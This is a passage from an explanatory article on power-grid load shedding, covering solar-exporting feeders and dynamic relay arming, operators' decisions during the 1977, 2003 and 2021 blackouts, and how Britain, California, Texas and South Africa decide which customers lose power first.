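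To correct its voltage, a grid needs equipment it can switch instead of disconnecting customers. EPRI notes that disconnecting power stations tends to worsen overvoltage too, and favours automatically controlled equipment that absorbs reactive power. RTE has automatic switching on about half of its reactors and capacitors. During a seven-second fault in Sweden, 35 such devices switched in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. The investigators also recommended automatic control of Spain's shunt reactors.

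A protection scheme could also order large batteries to absorb reactive power or to charge at full power. Charging lowers the voltage by loading the lines, but it adds demand, so it would have to happen before the grid runs short of power. EPRI mentions the extreme option of blacking out the area with high voltage to save the rest of the grid, but considers it very risky. Red Eléctrica doubts that protection could have confined the Iberian event to one area, because the peninsula's lines form a dense mesh and nobody could know in advance how much generation and load would be lost with the affected substations.

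The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, but overvoltage also caused one in North Macedonia, according to a later ENTSO-E report covered by Balkan Green Energy News. In Australia, AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) proposes studying how the sudden disconnection of many loads would affect voltage, particularly when demand is low.

### Feeders that export power

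Even in an ordinary shortage, load shedding can make matters worse if customers on a feeder generate more power than they use. Opening the feeder's breaker disconnects their solar panels along with their appliances, and the inverters that connect the panels to the grid normally shut down when they lose its voltage. Disconnecting a feeder therefore relieves the grid only of the feeder's net demand, and if the feeder was supplying a surplus, the grid loses that power.

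Take a feeder whose customers use 6 MW and have up to 8 MW of rooftop solar:

| | Evening | Cloudy midday | Sunny midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand | 6 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW |
| Rooftop solar output | 0 | 4 MW | 8 MW |
| Net flow | 6 MW into the feeder | 2 MW into the feeder | 2 MW out to the grid |
| Shortage elsewhere before the cut | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Shortage after the cut | 14 MW | 18 MW | 22 MW |

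Disconnecting the feeder cuts power to all its customers in each case. This reduces the shortage by 6 MW in the evening and by 2 MW on the cloudy day, but increases it by 2 MW on the sunny day, when the feeder is exporting power. Frequency then falls faster and sooner reaches the next setting, where relays may disconnect more exporting feeders.

Some solar panels make the shortage worse even if their feeder stays connected. If an eighth of the panels on the sunny feeder shut down at 49 Hz, its exports fall from 2 MW to 1 MW and the shortage grows by 1 MW.

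Load shedding in Britain in 2019 reduced demand on the transmission system by much less than the load it cut, because small generators disconnected at the same time. Ho and Riesz (2021), in *Distributed PV Integration*, report AEMO's measurements from South Australia, where the state's entire scheme controlled only 12 MW of net load at 13:36 on 7 November 2020, while rooftop solar was producing almost 1,200 MW. About half of the frequency steps on the distribution network would have disconnected more generation than demand. Together, the distribution feeders in the scheme exported power for nearly two hours, by as much as 60 MW.

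Ho and Riesz, who both worked at AEMO, estimated that the scheme needed 800–1,200 MW to work properly. They also estimated that 10–15% of the solar panels would shut down when frequency fell to 49 Hz, removing up to 180 MW of generation just as load shedding began. This mattered because South Australia had separated from the rest of the eastern grid about once every two years over the previous decade.

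### Arming relays by the direction of flow

The direct remedy is dynamic arming. A relay checks which way power is flowing and blocks its own trip command while the feeder is exporting. When the flow reverses, the relay rearms.

Suppose a scheme controls ten feeders at midday on a sunny day. Six are drawing 2 MW each and four are exporting 2 MW each. Disconnecting all ten relieves the grid of 12 MW of demand but removes 8 MW of supply, for a net gain of 4 MW. With dynamic arming, the scheme disconnects only the six that are drawing power. The grid gains the full 12 MW, and customers on the other four feeders keep their power.

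South Australia's distribution company, SA Power Networks, introduced dynamic arming with AEMO in May 2021, according to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*. Many sites needed new or upgraded relays, so the plan was to start with the feeders that exported most. Ho and Riesz forecast that without the change, the distribution part of the scheme could fall as low as −470 MW by 2025. Dynamic arming could add up to 620 MW.

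Dynamic arming prevents harmful cuts, but it can't create net demand on a feeder that has none. If all ten feeders in the example were exporting, every relay would block itself and the scheme would do nothing. Ho and Riesz expected dynamic arming and the other measures then in progress to restore no more than 250 MW in the worst periods, far below the 800 MW or more that the scheme needed.

AEMO therefore also limited imports. From October 2020 it calculated in real time how much power South Australia could safely import from the measured load available for shedding, rooftop solar output, the inertia of large generators and the available fast frequency response. Each megawatt of fast response replaced about one megawatt of load shedding. In simulations of 2020 conditions, the limits removed every case in which losing the interconnector was likely to cause a cascade, and most cases with a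 high risk of complications. The state and its network companies also added about 200 MW of load to the scheme.

Relay location also matters, because a relay at a substation that supplies several feeders measures only their combined flow and may stay armed even when some of them are exporting. For Victoria, AEMO studied dynamic arming on 66 kV lines, on 22 kV feeders and through customers' smart meters. Control at the customer's site could in principle disconnect appliances and leave the solar panels running, but it would require coordinating a very large number of devices within a fraction of a second.

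Another option is to turn down rooftop solar before an emergency, so that feeders draw power from the grid again. Three Victorian distribution companies tested a remote command for this across their networks in December 2025. AEMO's 2026 review reports that more than 90% of the equipped sites responded, reducing solar output by 54 MW. That is much less than the hundreds of megawatts by which South Australia's scheme fell short in 2020.

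Between 1 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, South Australia reached AEMO's first warning level for very low grid demand 21 times and the second level six times. Up to half of Australia's solar installations between 200 kW and 5 MW still do not meet the current inverter standard, particularly its rules on staying connected through disturbances. AEMO is now reviewing whether the load-shedding schemes across the eastern grid are adequate.

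Western Australia, which has a separate grid, has planned a similar change. The Western Australian Government's *TDOWG Meeting 34* (2021) sets out a path from a "set and forget" scheme to relays that block tripping when power flows in reverse, and then to schemes that adapt to conditions. Engineers tested the existing scheme against many combinations of demand, solar output, inertia and size of generation loss. The recommendations included live monitoring of the load available for shedding, relays closer to customers, triggers based on the rate of change of frequency, and more frequency control from batteries.

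According to EPRI, many operators have historically checked how much load their schemes could disconnect only once a year or less, and mainly for times of peak demand. A scheme could pass such a check on a winter evening and still have almost nothing useful to cut on a sunny spring afternoon. Some control rooms now show live how much load each frequency step would disconnect, so operators can reduce imports or buy more reserves when the amount is too low.

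## The operator's decision to cut customers

When frequency collapses in seconds, relays have to act without operators, but many shortages build up over minutes or hours. For example, power stations may fail one after another on a cold night, or the lines into a city may slowly overload. Control room operators then have time to order a cut themselves, sometimes while frequency is still normal and no relay would act, but they may also hesitate.

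### From alert to rotating outage

North American grid operators use three levels of energy emergency alert. Under NERC's definition, an energy emergency occurs when a supplier has exhausted all other options and can no longer meet its customers' expected needs (NWPP, 2017). At level 1, all available generation is in use. MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022), which apply in much of the central United States, list the measures for levels 2 and 3. At level 2, operators call on demand management programmes and contingency reserves, buy emergency power, appeal to the public to save electricity and prepare to shed firm load. At level 3, they shed it through rolling outages in a defined area.

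Grid operators can set numerical thresholds for these levels. In 2021 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the separate grid serving most of the state, based its thresholds mainly on the reserves that could still respond to a fall in frequency. Level 1 began when these reserves fell below 2,300 MW and level 2 when they fell below 1,750 MW, in each case if operators did not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. Level 3 began below 1,430 MW. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), FERC and NERC's official inquiry into that winter's emergency, lists these thresholds.

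The instruction to shed firm load is normally just a number of megawatts. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), north of Texas, each company cuts a share in proportion to its load. If the pool orders a cut of 1,000 MW, a company that serves 30% of the load has to cut 300 MW. Its staff choose which feeders to disconnect and open the breakers, remotely where they can.

Utilities then rotate the outage to share the burden. A company that has to cut 100 MW for three hours and has six groups of feeders, each drawing 100 MW, can disconnect each group for half an hour. It needs to disconnect the next group before reconnecting the previous one, or the total cut will briefly fall below the amount ordered.

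The grid operator decides when to cut power and how much, while local companies decide which customers lose it. The person who gives the order may therefore not know which sites will lose power.

### Authority and duty

NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable, by acting themselves or by giving operating instructions to others. IRO-001 puts the same duty on reliability coordinators for their wider areas. A company that receives an instruction must carry it out unless that is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Harm to the customers who lose power does not in itself excuse the company. Under COM-002, staff who receive a spoken instruction must repeat it back or ask to hear it again.

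NERC's emergency operations standard, *EOP-011-4* (2026), requires companies that balance generation and load to have a written plan, reviewed by their reliability coordinator, that provides for transmission operators to shed load manually. Transmission operators must also have their own plans. In 2021, an earlier version already required them to be able to cut load fast enough for the emergency and to minimise the overlap between feeders used for manual cuts and those reserved for UFLS.

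Together, these rules require operators to shed load when nothing else will keep the grid reliable. Operators may still not recognise when that is the case, and two of the best-known American blackouts happened after operators failed to cut load in time.

### New York, 13 July 1977

Con Edison, which supplies New York City and most of Westchester County to its north, lost two major transmission lines to lightning at 8:37 p.m. and two more at 8:56. Faulty equipment kept three of the four out of service and disconnected other lines. A large generator also shut down, although its protective equipment had worked correctly. Power from neighbouring utilities made up the shortage but overloaded the remaining connections. By 9:30 all of them had disconnected, and six minutes later the whole system had lost power.

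The operator therefore had more than half an hour after the second strike to reduce the load on those connections. FERC's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) concluded that timely manual load shedding, or more generation within the city, could and should have prevented the shutdown. The senior dispatcher of the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities, had repeatedly advised or directed Con Edison to shed load.

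Part of the explanation is that the operator did not realise that an important connection to the west was effectively unavailable, and paid too little attention to how long the other connections could carry an overload. He also did not promptly call for more generation. FERC considered the control room's equipment old-fashioned but adequate, and put the main responsibility on managers who had not prepared their staff for a major emergency.

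The phrase "advice or directives" points to another weakness. An operator can weigh advice against his own view of the situation but is supposed to follow a directive. FERC recommended clearer channels of authority and terminology between the utility and the pool, simpler controls for manual load shedding, and operator selection and training that included testing under stress. Today's rules on operating instructions address the same weakness.

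Con Edison also had an automatic load-shedding system. According to *Con Ed tells how it happened* (1977), a summary of the company's first account, this system should have prevented the failure. The company later admitted that it had been wrong to rely on it as a last line of defence. Relying on automatic shedding may make it easier for operators to put off a manual cut, although FERC did not name this as a cause.

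More than 8 million people lost power for 5 to 25 hours. Looters struck over 1,600 businesses, according to PBS's *Charlie Durkin, Con Edison Operator*. A cut at nine o'clock would have left some districts without power on a hot summer night, but it would probably have kept the rest of the city supplied.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The operators at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, did not know they had an emergency. Their alarm software had failed shortly after 14:00. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Their power shifted to smaller lines, which then began to fail.

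Neighbouring grid operators phoned to warn of overloads. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings and said the unit might not stay connected. Control room staff rarely shared these warnings with one another, and they thought the problem was on somebody else's network. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never declared an emergency and never tried to shed load.

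At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line, a fourth 345 kV line, opened on overload and set off the cascade that spread across the north-east. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) simulated disconnecting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the line opened. This raised the voltage at one end of the line from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal and lowered the line's loading from 120% to 101% of its emergency rating. The investigators concluded that a cut of this size could have averted the blackout, which eventually interrupted 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

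It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have made such a cut. The company had no automatic scheme and could open few feeders by remote control. Its emergency load-cutting plan was meant for energy shortages and relied on sending staff out to switch groups of feeders. Only 24 minutes passed between the loss of the third line and the loss of Sammis–Star, and the amount of load to cut grew rapidly as the smaller lines failed. Even an operator who understood the danger at 15:41 might not have disconnected 1,500 MW in time.

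### Protecting the person who gives the order

A successful cut is hard to defend afterwards because the customers who lost power can complain, while the blackout it prevented never happened. An operator who waits may find that no cut was needed, or can blame lightning if the grid collapses. After the 1977 blackout, Con Edison received more than 4,000 claims and did not expect to pay them.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force worried that operators would hesitate to cut customers for fear of lawsuits or other retaliation. It recommended that legislators and regulators shield organisations and individuals who start load shedding under approved guidelines from liability. It also wanted the authorities to state publicly that such a cut is not a sign of operator failure.

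The response in the United States was modest. The U.S. Department of Energy reported that by 2006 some state regulators had said informally that adequate protection already existed, and that FERC had offered to consider limits on liability in utilities' tariffs case by case. Canadian provinces and territories reported that their existing laws, regulations and tariffs were sufficient. NERC had meanwhile adopted standards that told operators when to start a manual cut, which made it easier to show that a decision followed the rules.

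Legal protection is sensible, but it probably would not have changed the outcome in either city. FERC traced the inaction in New York to poor preparation, and FirstEnergy's staff did not recognise the emergency until it was nearly too late. Training, working alarms, and breakers that operators can open from the control room would have helped more.

### Texas, 15 February 2021: the first two hours

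In Texas, operators did cut load, but they were minutes away from being too late. An arctic front had pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. At about 10 p.m., power stations began to fail quickly, mostly because equipment froze, and the grid lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation in three hours.

ERCOT can import only a little over 1,000 MW from neighbouring grids, so it had to restore the balance almost entirely by itself. The table follows FERC and NERC's chronology. Total cuts are the firm load that ERCOT had ordered companies to disconnect by each time listed.

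| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Event | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 Hz | Alert level 1; ERCOT calls on 847 MW of contracted demand cuts | 0 |
| 1:07 | 59.868 Hz | Alert level 2; ERCOT prepares further contracted cuts | 0 |
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | Alert level 3; first order to cut firm load | 1,000 MW |
| 1:26 | 60.001 Hz | Frequency recovers briefly | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | Second order, after more power stations fail | 2,000 MW |
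| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | Third order | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | Nine-minute timers start on generators' relays | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | Lowest frequency | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | Fourth order; frequency is back above 59.4 Hz within the minute | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising | Fifth order | 10,500 MW |
| 2:02 | Above 60 Hz | The last cuts are still taking effect | 10,500 MW |

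By the time of the first order, the grid had become very sensitive to small losses of generation. At 1:18 a unit producing only 133 MW disconnected, which lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. Other generators could hardly respond because their governors had already opened the valves and little spare output remained.

The greatest danger came from timers that could disconnect generators. Texas rules allowed this once frequency had stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. It stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Another 4 minutes and 37 seconds at that level could have shut down about 17,000 MW of generation.

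FERC and NERC say that losing 17,000 MW of generation could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid, and a rough calculation supports them. The grid's stored energy during the emergency was between 254 and 349 GW·s. If the 17,000 MW had disconnected together, the RoCoF formula shows that frequency would at first have fallen by about 1.5 to 2 Hz per second, or faster once the lost machines' inertia is subtracted. ERCOT's three UFLS steps lie between 59.3 and 58.5 Hz, so frequency would have passed through all of them in about half a second, roughly the time the relays need to act. Together, the three steps should cut at least 25% of load. At that moment, 25% of load was about 15,400 MW, less than the 17,000 MW of generation at risk.

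The margin was small partly because a spoken order takes time to reach the breakers. ERCOT ordered another 3,000 MW of cuts at 1:50, but total load was slightly higher four minutes later. By 2:15, load had fallen by 10,745 MW, close to the total ordered. A UFLS relay would have acted in half a second, but only after frequency had fallen to 59.3 Hz. Frequency came so close to that setting that relays disconnected about 276 MW.

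With hindsight, ERCOT's first orders were too small. After the first 1,000 MW, it ordered no further cuts for 25 minutes, although its reserves at 1:26 were still below the threshold for level 3. A larger cut at 1:20 would have left a larger margin for the failures that followed. But frequency had just returned to normal, and operators could not know how many more power stations would freeze. FERC and NERC judged that the operators had implemented the emergency measures correctly.

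### Three days of outages

The immediate danger had passed by 2:30 a.m., and ERCOT had allowed companies to reconnect 1,500 MW. More power stations then failed. By 7 p.m. on 15 February, ERCOT had ordered cuts totalling 20,000 MW, and it did not order the last of the load restored until late on 17 February. For over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half of the record winter demand.

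The same cold front caused far smaller cuts in the neighbouring SPP and MISO areas, because they could import power from regions with milder weather. SPP cut at most 2,718 MW, for a little over four hours across two days. MISO cut 700 MW for under three hours to cover its energy shortage, and made further cuts to relieve overloaded lines. Imports into the two areas peaked at nearly 13,000 MW.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, because of ordered cuts or storm damage to local lines. FERC and NERC cite a press count of at least 210 deaths, most connected to the outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The Texas health department's final count was 246. BuzzFeed News compared deaths that week with the number normally expected and estimated a toll of about 700, with a range of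 426 to 978.

Operators probably prevented a statewide blackout, which would have left everyone without power in the same cold. But so many people died because the cuts lasted for days and often affected the same homes.

### Why the outages did not rotate

Rotation works only if a company has many more feeders available than it needs to disconnect. Texas companies had to exclude feeders carrying at least 25% of load, so that underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) could disconnect them if frequency fell suddenly again. They also excluded the many feeders that served critical customers, such as hospitals, police and fire stations and water works, so everyone else on those feeders kept their power too.

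The table illustrates the effect for a hypothetical grid with 70,000 MW of load that reserves 25% for UFLS. It shows how long each remaining feeder would be off per day if companies rotated the outage perfectly. The shares for critical feeders are invented.

| Cut ordered | Critical feeders carry 30% of load | Critical feeders carry 50% of load |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 46 minutes | 1.4 hours |
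| 10,500 MW | 8 hours | 14 hours |
| 20,000 MW | 15 hours | All day, and the cut is still 2,500 MW short |

In the last case, the company cannot rotate outages and has to start disconnecting feeders reserved for underfrequency load shedding (UFLS). Texas companies disconnected some of these feeders. Each one they disconnected by hand was no longer available to the automatic scheme, so the grid became less able to survive another sudden loss of generation.

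The orders ranged from 14% to 28% of ERCOT's peak load, much more than companies had planned to cut. FERC and NERC found that existing plans allowed for rotating outages of far less than 20,000 MW. ERCOT had cancelled its load-shedding drills for that winter because of the pandemic. As a result, many customers went without power for days while others never lost it, and researchers have since studied which neighbourhoods were in each group.

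### Cutting power to the gas supply

Some of the feeders that companies disconnected carried electricity to the gas industry, which supplied fuel to the power stations. Wells, processing plants and compressors can depend on grid electricity. When they lose it, less gas reaches the generators, the shortage of electricity grows, and operators may have to cut more load.

Texas utilities could have protected these sites, but only if gas companies notified them that the sites were critical. Most of the facilities in the inquiry's survey had no such protection. ERCOT did not foresee the problem because it did not choose the feeders. After a cold spell in February 2011, investigators had already named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads.

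Load shedding made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems during the emergency had already had them by 14 February, before ERCOT cut any firm load. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58% of the fall in gas production across the region, and loss of electricity accounted for a little over a fifth. That fifth includes sites where the storm had brought down power lines, which FERC and NERC could not separate from sites affected by load shedding. At gas processing plants, power cuts accounted for 15% of the decline on 14 February and 21% on 17 February. The increase is consistent with load shedding having a modest effect.

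Texas passed a law in June 2021 that required officials to map the electricity supply chain and regulators to write rules for designating critical gas facilities. Only a facility that has prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, so a company can't rely on the designation instead of protecting its wells against frost. The state has since also changed its law on cutting off very large customers.

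The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) calls the protection of critical gas facilities essential to reliable grid operation. EOP-011-4 also covers cuts that customers have agreed to. Operators' plans must exclude critical gas facilities from interruptible load and demand response during extreme cold, so that a gas company can't sell the grid an emergency reduction in its electricity use that would cut off a power station's fuel.

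## Who is cut first, and who decided the order

The shedding order ranks who loses power first and who keeps it. If a utility exempts a gas compressor from an outage, it has to disconnect another feeder instead. No single body draws up the order. Engineers set the size of the cut, governments and regulators decide who is exempt, and utilities choose feeders from what remains. Customers who have sold the right to interrupt their supply usually lose power first. For other customers, much depends on who shares their feeder.

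### Who decides what

Even in an automatic scheme, engineers have to rank loads, because they assign each feeder to a frequency step. Spain's scheme was set to cut hydroelectric pumps before any customers. When there is time to order a cut, more organizations have a say in who loses power.

| | Great Britain | California | Texas | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the size of the cut | NESO; in a long shortage, a government minister | The state's grid operator | ERCOT | Eskom, the state power company |
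| Sets duties and exemptions | The energy department | The Public Utilities Commission | The legislature and two state commissions | The industry's technical committee and the energy regulator |
| Main document | Electricity Supply Emergency Code | Priority system for rotating outages | Commission rules on reliability and critical loads | Code of practice NRS 048-9 |
| Chooses the feeders | Network companies | Utilities | Utilities | Eskom and municipalities |
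| Hears objections | The energy department | The utility, then the commission | The Public Utility Commission | The courts |

The bodies that write the exemptions consult very different groups. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) requires the energy department to consult NESO, the network companies, affected generators and an industry forum before changing the code. That list does not name households or patients' groups.

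California's process is more open. The chapter *Electrical And Gas Corporations* (2010) of the California Public Utilities Code requires the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to rank customers by public benefit and need. CPUC does this in public proceedings where utilities, manufacturers and ratepayers' advocates file arguments. During the state's 2001 power shortage, it also invited customers to apply for exemption from blackouts on health and safety grounds, and reported that nearly 10,000 did. Large sports stadiums wanted exemptions during events, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC allows business to apply for exemptions from blackouts*.

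The commission granted this temporary status to 405 customers and let it expire in September 2003. CPUC's *Curtailment Priorities*, an April 2002 decision, gives several reasons. The process had been expensive, and the commission wanted businesses to bear the risk their sites posed to the community so that they would have a reason to reduce it.

A customer can usually contest its own place in the order but not the order itself. In California, a utility must give 15 days' notice before it reclassifies a customer. The customer can complain to the commission but has to show that the utility broke a law or a commission rule. In Great Britain, a site that fails to get protected status can ask the energy department to decide. Neither route helps much once a cut has begun. Southern California Edison, a utility, gives essential customers a phone number to call if it disconnects them by mistake.

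### Customers who sell the right to be interrupted

California's utilities have offered lower rates since the mid-1980s to customers who agree to interruptions, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Such contracts let customers decide what an interruption is worth to them, but they work only if customers expect to be interrupted.

Draft findings by the California Public Utilities Commission from 2001 put the discounts to Southern California Edison's interruptible customers at more than $900 million since the start of 1996. Over 78% of these customers had pledged to cut 99% of their load. When the shortage came, the commission temporarily stopped them from leaving the programme and suspended the penalties for failing to cut. According to the draft, letting them leave without consequence would reward bad judgement and shift outages onto others. The final decision gave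 them 15 days to leave or change the amount they had pledged.

Some hospitals and prisons were also in these programmes, so they received a discount for being interruptible while their essential status exempted them from rotating outages. The commission let them stay, but capped the load they could pledge at half their average peak. They also had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they could meet their essential needs during an interruption. Fuel pipelines had joined too, and their interruptions contributed to tight supplies of petrol and diesel. Texas had a similar problem with gas companies 20 years later.

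California also let customers avoid rotating outages by committing to reduce the load of their entire circuit by up to 20%, in steps of 5%, whenever the utility asked. CPUC's *Decision No. 91584*, a draft of the priority system, allowed several customers on a circuit to file a joint plan. The option suits a factory with its own circuit better than a shop that would have to persuade hundreds of neighbours to take part.

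### Who is protected

Great Britain sorts protected sites into four tiers:

- **Tier 0** covers energy infrastructure, such as power stations and gas compressors, whose loss would worsen the shortage.
- **Tier 1** covers sites where a power cut would soon put lives at risk, mainly hospitals with emergency departments or intensive care.
- **Tier 2** covers services whose loss would seriously harm public health, essential services or national security. Ambulance control centres, prisons, water works, large care homes and some data centres can qualify.
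- **Tier 3** covers industrial plants that repeated cuts would damage, such as glass and steel works. An independent assessor has to confirm the expected cost.

Sites in tiers 1 and 2 need the backing of a government department. Most applicants must also show that they cannot install standby generation or cannot run their service on it alone. During a cut, protected sites must reduce their electricity use to what the protected function needs, unless they have agreed an exemption.

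Everyone else belongs to one of 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand. For a shortage at peak hours, NESO disconnects the blocks in alphabetical order for three hours each, and the next emergency starts where the last one stopped. If every evening peak required a 10% cut, two blocks would lose power each evening, and each customer would be cut off once every nine evenings.

California has 13 categories of essential customer, listed in Southern California Edison's *Essential Use Customer Classification and Priority System for Rotating Outages*. They include police and fire services, hospitals, national defence, telephone companies and air traffic control. Water and sewage works have no blanket exemption, because exempting all of them would have removed too many circuits from the rotating outages. They can request individual exemptions in an emergency, and the state's utilities commission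 expects utilities to grant them.

Most essential customers lose their routine protection if they have enough backup generation to run their critical activities for an hour, the expected length of an outage. This rule used to apply to hospitals. In 2001, rolling blackouts cut power to at least 12 hospitals that had backup generators, according to California Healthline's *Large Hospitals Exempted from Blackouts*. After an emergency motion on behalf of more than 500 hospitals, the commission exempted hospitals with more than 100 beds, whether or not they had generators. It later exempted smaller hospitals, and then skilled nursing facilities.

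Texas gives utilities more discretion. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability and Continuity of Service* defines critical loads as those crucial to public safety, including hospitals, police and fire stations and important water facilities. Since the 2021 emergency, utilities have also had to prioritise critical gas facilities, which a separate state commission designates, but each utility may decide how to rank them against other critical loads. It must file its load-shedding plan and its list of critical customers or circuits with the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT.

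South Africa's system is easier for customers to follow. Eskom announces load shedding in numbered stages, each representing up to another 1,000 MW of cuts. Eskom and the municipalities publish timetables showing when each area will lose power at each stage. In many areas, stage 1 means three two-hour cuts in four days and stage 4 means twelve. Large industrial customers that can reduce their load on instruction do so instead of switching off completely. In May 2023 the High Court in Pretoria ordered the minister responsible for Eskom to take reasonable steps to keep public hospitals, schools and police stations supplied during load shedding, because they had not been reliably spared.

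### The hospital's neighbours

A utility that can only switch off whole feeders has to exempt every customer who shares a feeder with a hospital. In 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, had fewer than 1,700 essential customers, but about 2 million customers were exempt because they shared a feeder with one. That is nearly 1,200 exempt customers for each essential customer. If the ratio was the same at the state's other large utilities, 5.8 million customer accounts in California were exempt only because they shared a feeder with an essential customer.

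This protection is accidental and can disappear without notice, because utilities often reconfigure their circuits. It also makes outages longer for everyone else. California requires each utility to keep at least 40% of its load available for rotating outages, so that it can always cut enough to prevent automatic load shedding or a collapse. Each new exemption used up some of the margin:

| Share of load available for rotating outages | PG&E | Southern California Edison |
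|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption of small hospitals | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| After small hospitals | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| After skilled nursing facilities | 40.6% | 46% |

Suppose PG&E had to cut 10% of its load around the clock. Each customer in the rota would lose power for about 4.7 hours a day if the rota covered 51% of load, and 5.9 hours if it covered 40.6%. The nursing facilities' own consumption accounts for little of this difference, because most of the exempted load on a shared circuit belongs to other customers.

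The obvious remedy is to give the essential customer a separate circuit or switch. PG&E put the cost of a new circuit at $500,000 to $1 million, and the commission ordered utilities to look for cheaper projects, such as remote-controlled switches for hospitals close to a substation. It also asked them to consider whether helping an essential customer buy a generator would cost less.

Great Britain limits the problem by restricting which sites it protects. A site normally qualifies only if it has its own feeder or if protecting it would spare little or no other load. A site that doesn't qualify can pay for its own feeder or install a generator, and the energy department can make exceptions. The British rota divides about 90% of demand into eighteen blocks of 5%, so it should have far more load available to cut than PG&E's did.

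### People who depend on medical equipment at home

None of the British, Californian or Texan rules guarantees power to a person who relies on a ventilator or another medical device at home. National Grid, a network company in Great Britain, says the rota for power cuts still includes homes on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help. It advises people who depend on powered medical equipment to speak to their healthcare provider if they have no plan for a power cut.

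About 22,000 PG&E customers in California were on life support in 2001. *Rotating Outage Programs*, a draft of a California Public Utilities Commission decision that year, did not class them as essential but required utilities to phone them when an outage was imminent. Commission staff had also wanted utilities to inspect these customers' backup batteries, but the commission refused because utilities lacked the expertise and could become liable for injuries or deaths.

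Texas' definition of critical loads includes customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. A doctor certifies the need, and the utility may not dispute the diagnosis. The designation gives these customers notice of interruptions and some protection against disconnection for unpaid bills. However, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Load Industrial Customers, Critical Load Public Safety Customers* (2018) states that the designation does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply.

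The likely reason is again that power is cut by whole feeder, so exempting 22,000 homes scattered across the region would probably have pushed PG&E well below the 40% limit. A phone call exempts no load, but the patient must then find a battery or another place to stay, perhaps within minutes.

California also refused priority to homes exposed to extreme heat or cold. CPUC's *Extreme Temperature* bases this decision on medical evidence that interruptions of up to 90 minutes pose little risk. The danger typically begins after more than eight hours of cold or two days of heat. This is a reasonable basis for refusing priority in short rotating outages, but not in outages that last for days, as in Texas in 2021.

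### Selective cuts take time

Protected status is worth most when operators have plenty of warning. Great Britain's rules show this clearly:

| Kind of cut | Warning | Use of the protected list |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic under-frequency load shedding | None | No guarantee |
| Cut that the system operator orders under the Grid Code | Often short | Allowed where technically feasible |
| Demand Control Rotation Protocol, an industry-run rota | At least 8 hours | Where reasonably practicable |
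| Rota under the emergency code | Usually a day or more | Network companies must use reasonable endeavours |

An older version of National Grid's *Operating Code 6*, the part of the Grid Code on demand cuts, did not extend the emergency code's protection to these quicker methods. NESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) proposed allowing, but not requiring, network companies to use the protected list for the first 20% of demand, and the change took effect that October.

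For cuts between 20% and 40% of demand, the required speed still made it impossible to spare protected sites. NESO's *Draft Final Modification Report GC0162* (2023) proposed allowing five minutes for each further 5% of demand, so going from 20% to 40% could take 20 minutes. The working group, which included the system operator and network companies, accepted the slower pace because such a cut would follow a warning issued the previous afternoon.

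The group also discussed two weaknesses. The rota blocks can overlap with the feeders reserved for automatic load shedding, the same conflict that Texas companies faced in 2021. Several network companies also could not cancel a disconnection once their systems had started it, so an operator who realises halfway through that the cut is too large may have to let it finish.

### Data centres and Texas Senate Bill 6

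The largest customers connect directly to the transmission grid, so rotating outages on neighbourhood feeders don't affect them. When California's utility commission first wrote its rules, few customers had such connections, and most utilities left them out of the outages. As their number grew, the commission decided in 2001 that voltage alone was no reason to exempt them. PG&E warned that it could not easily cut off about 75% of them without their cooperation. Any that refused to reduce load would therefore face a penalty of $6 per kilowatt-hour, and the utility could install a remote switch at their expense.

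After the 2021 emergency, Texas considered which customers to cut first. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, which gives ERCOT and the utilities three ways to reduce the load of data centres and other large customers.

The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires utilities to have a protocol and equipment for reducing a new transmission-voltage customer's load when ERCOT orders firm load shedding, and these must be in place before the customer connects. The requirement covers non-critical loads connected after 31 December 2025, and the utility must coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Another law firm, Pillsbury, lists critical industrial and natural gas facilities as exceptions.

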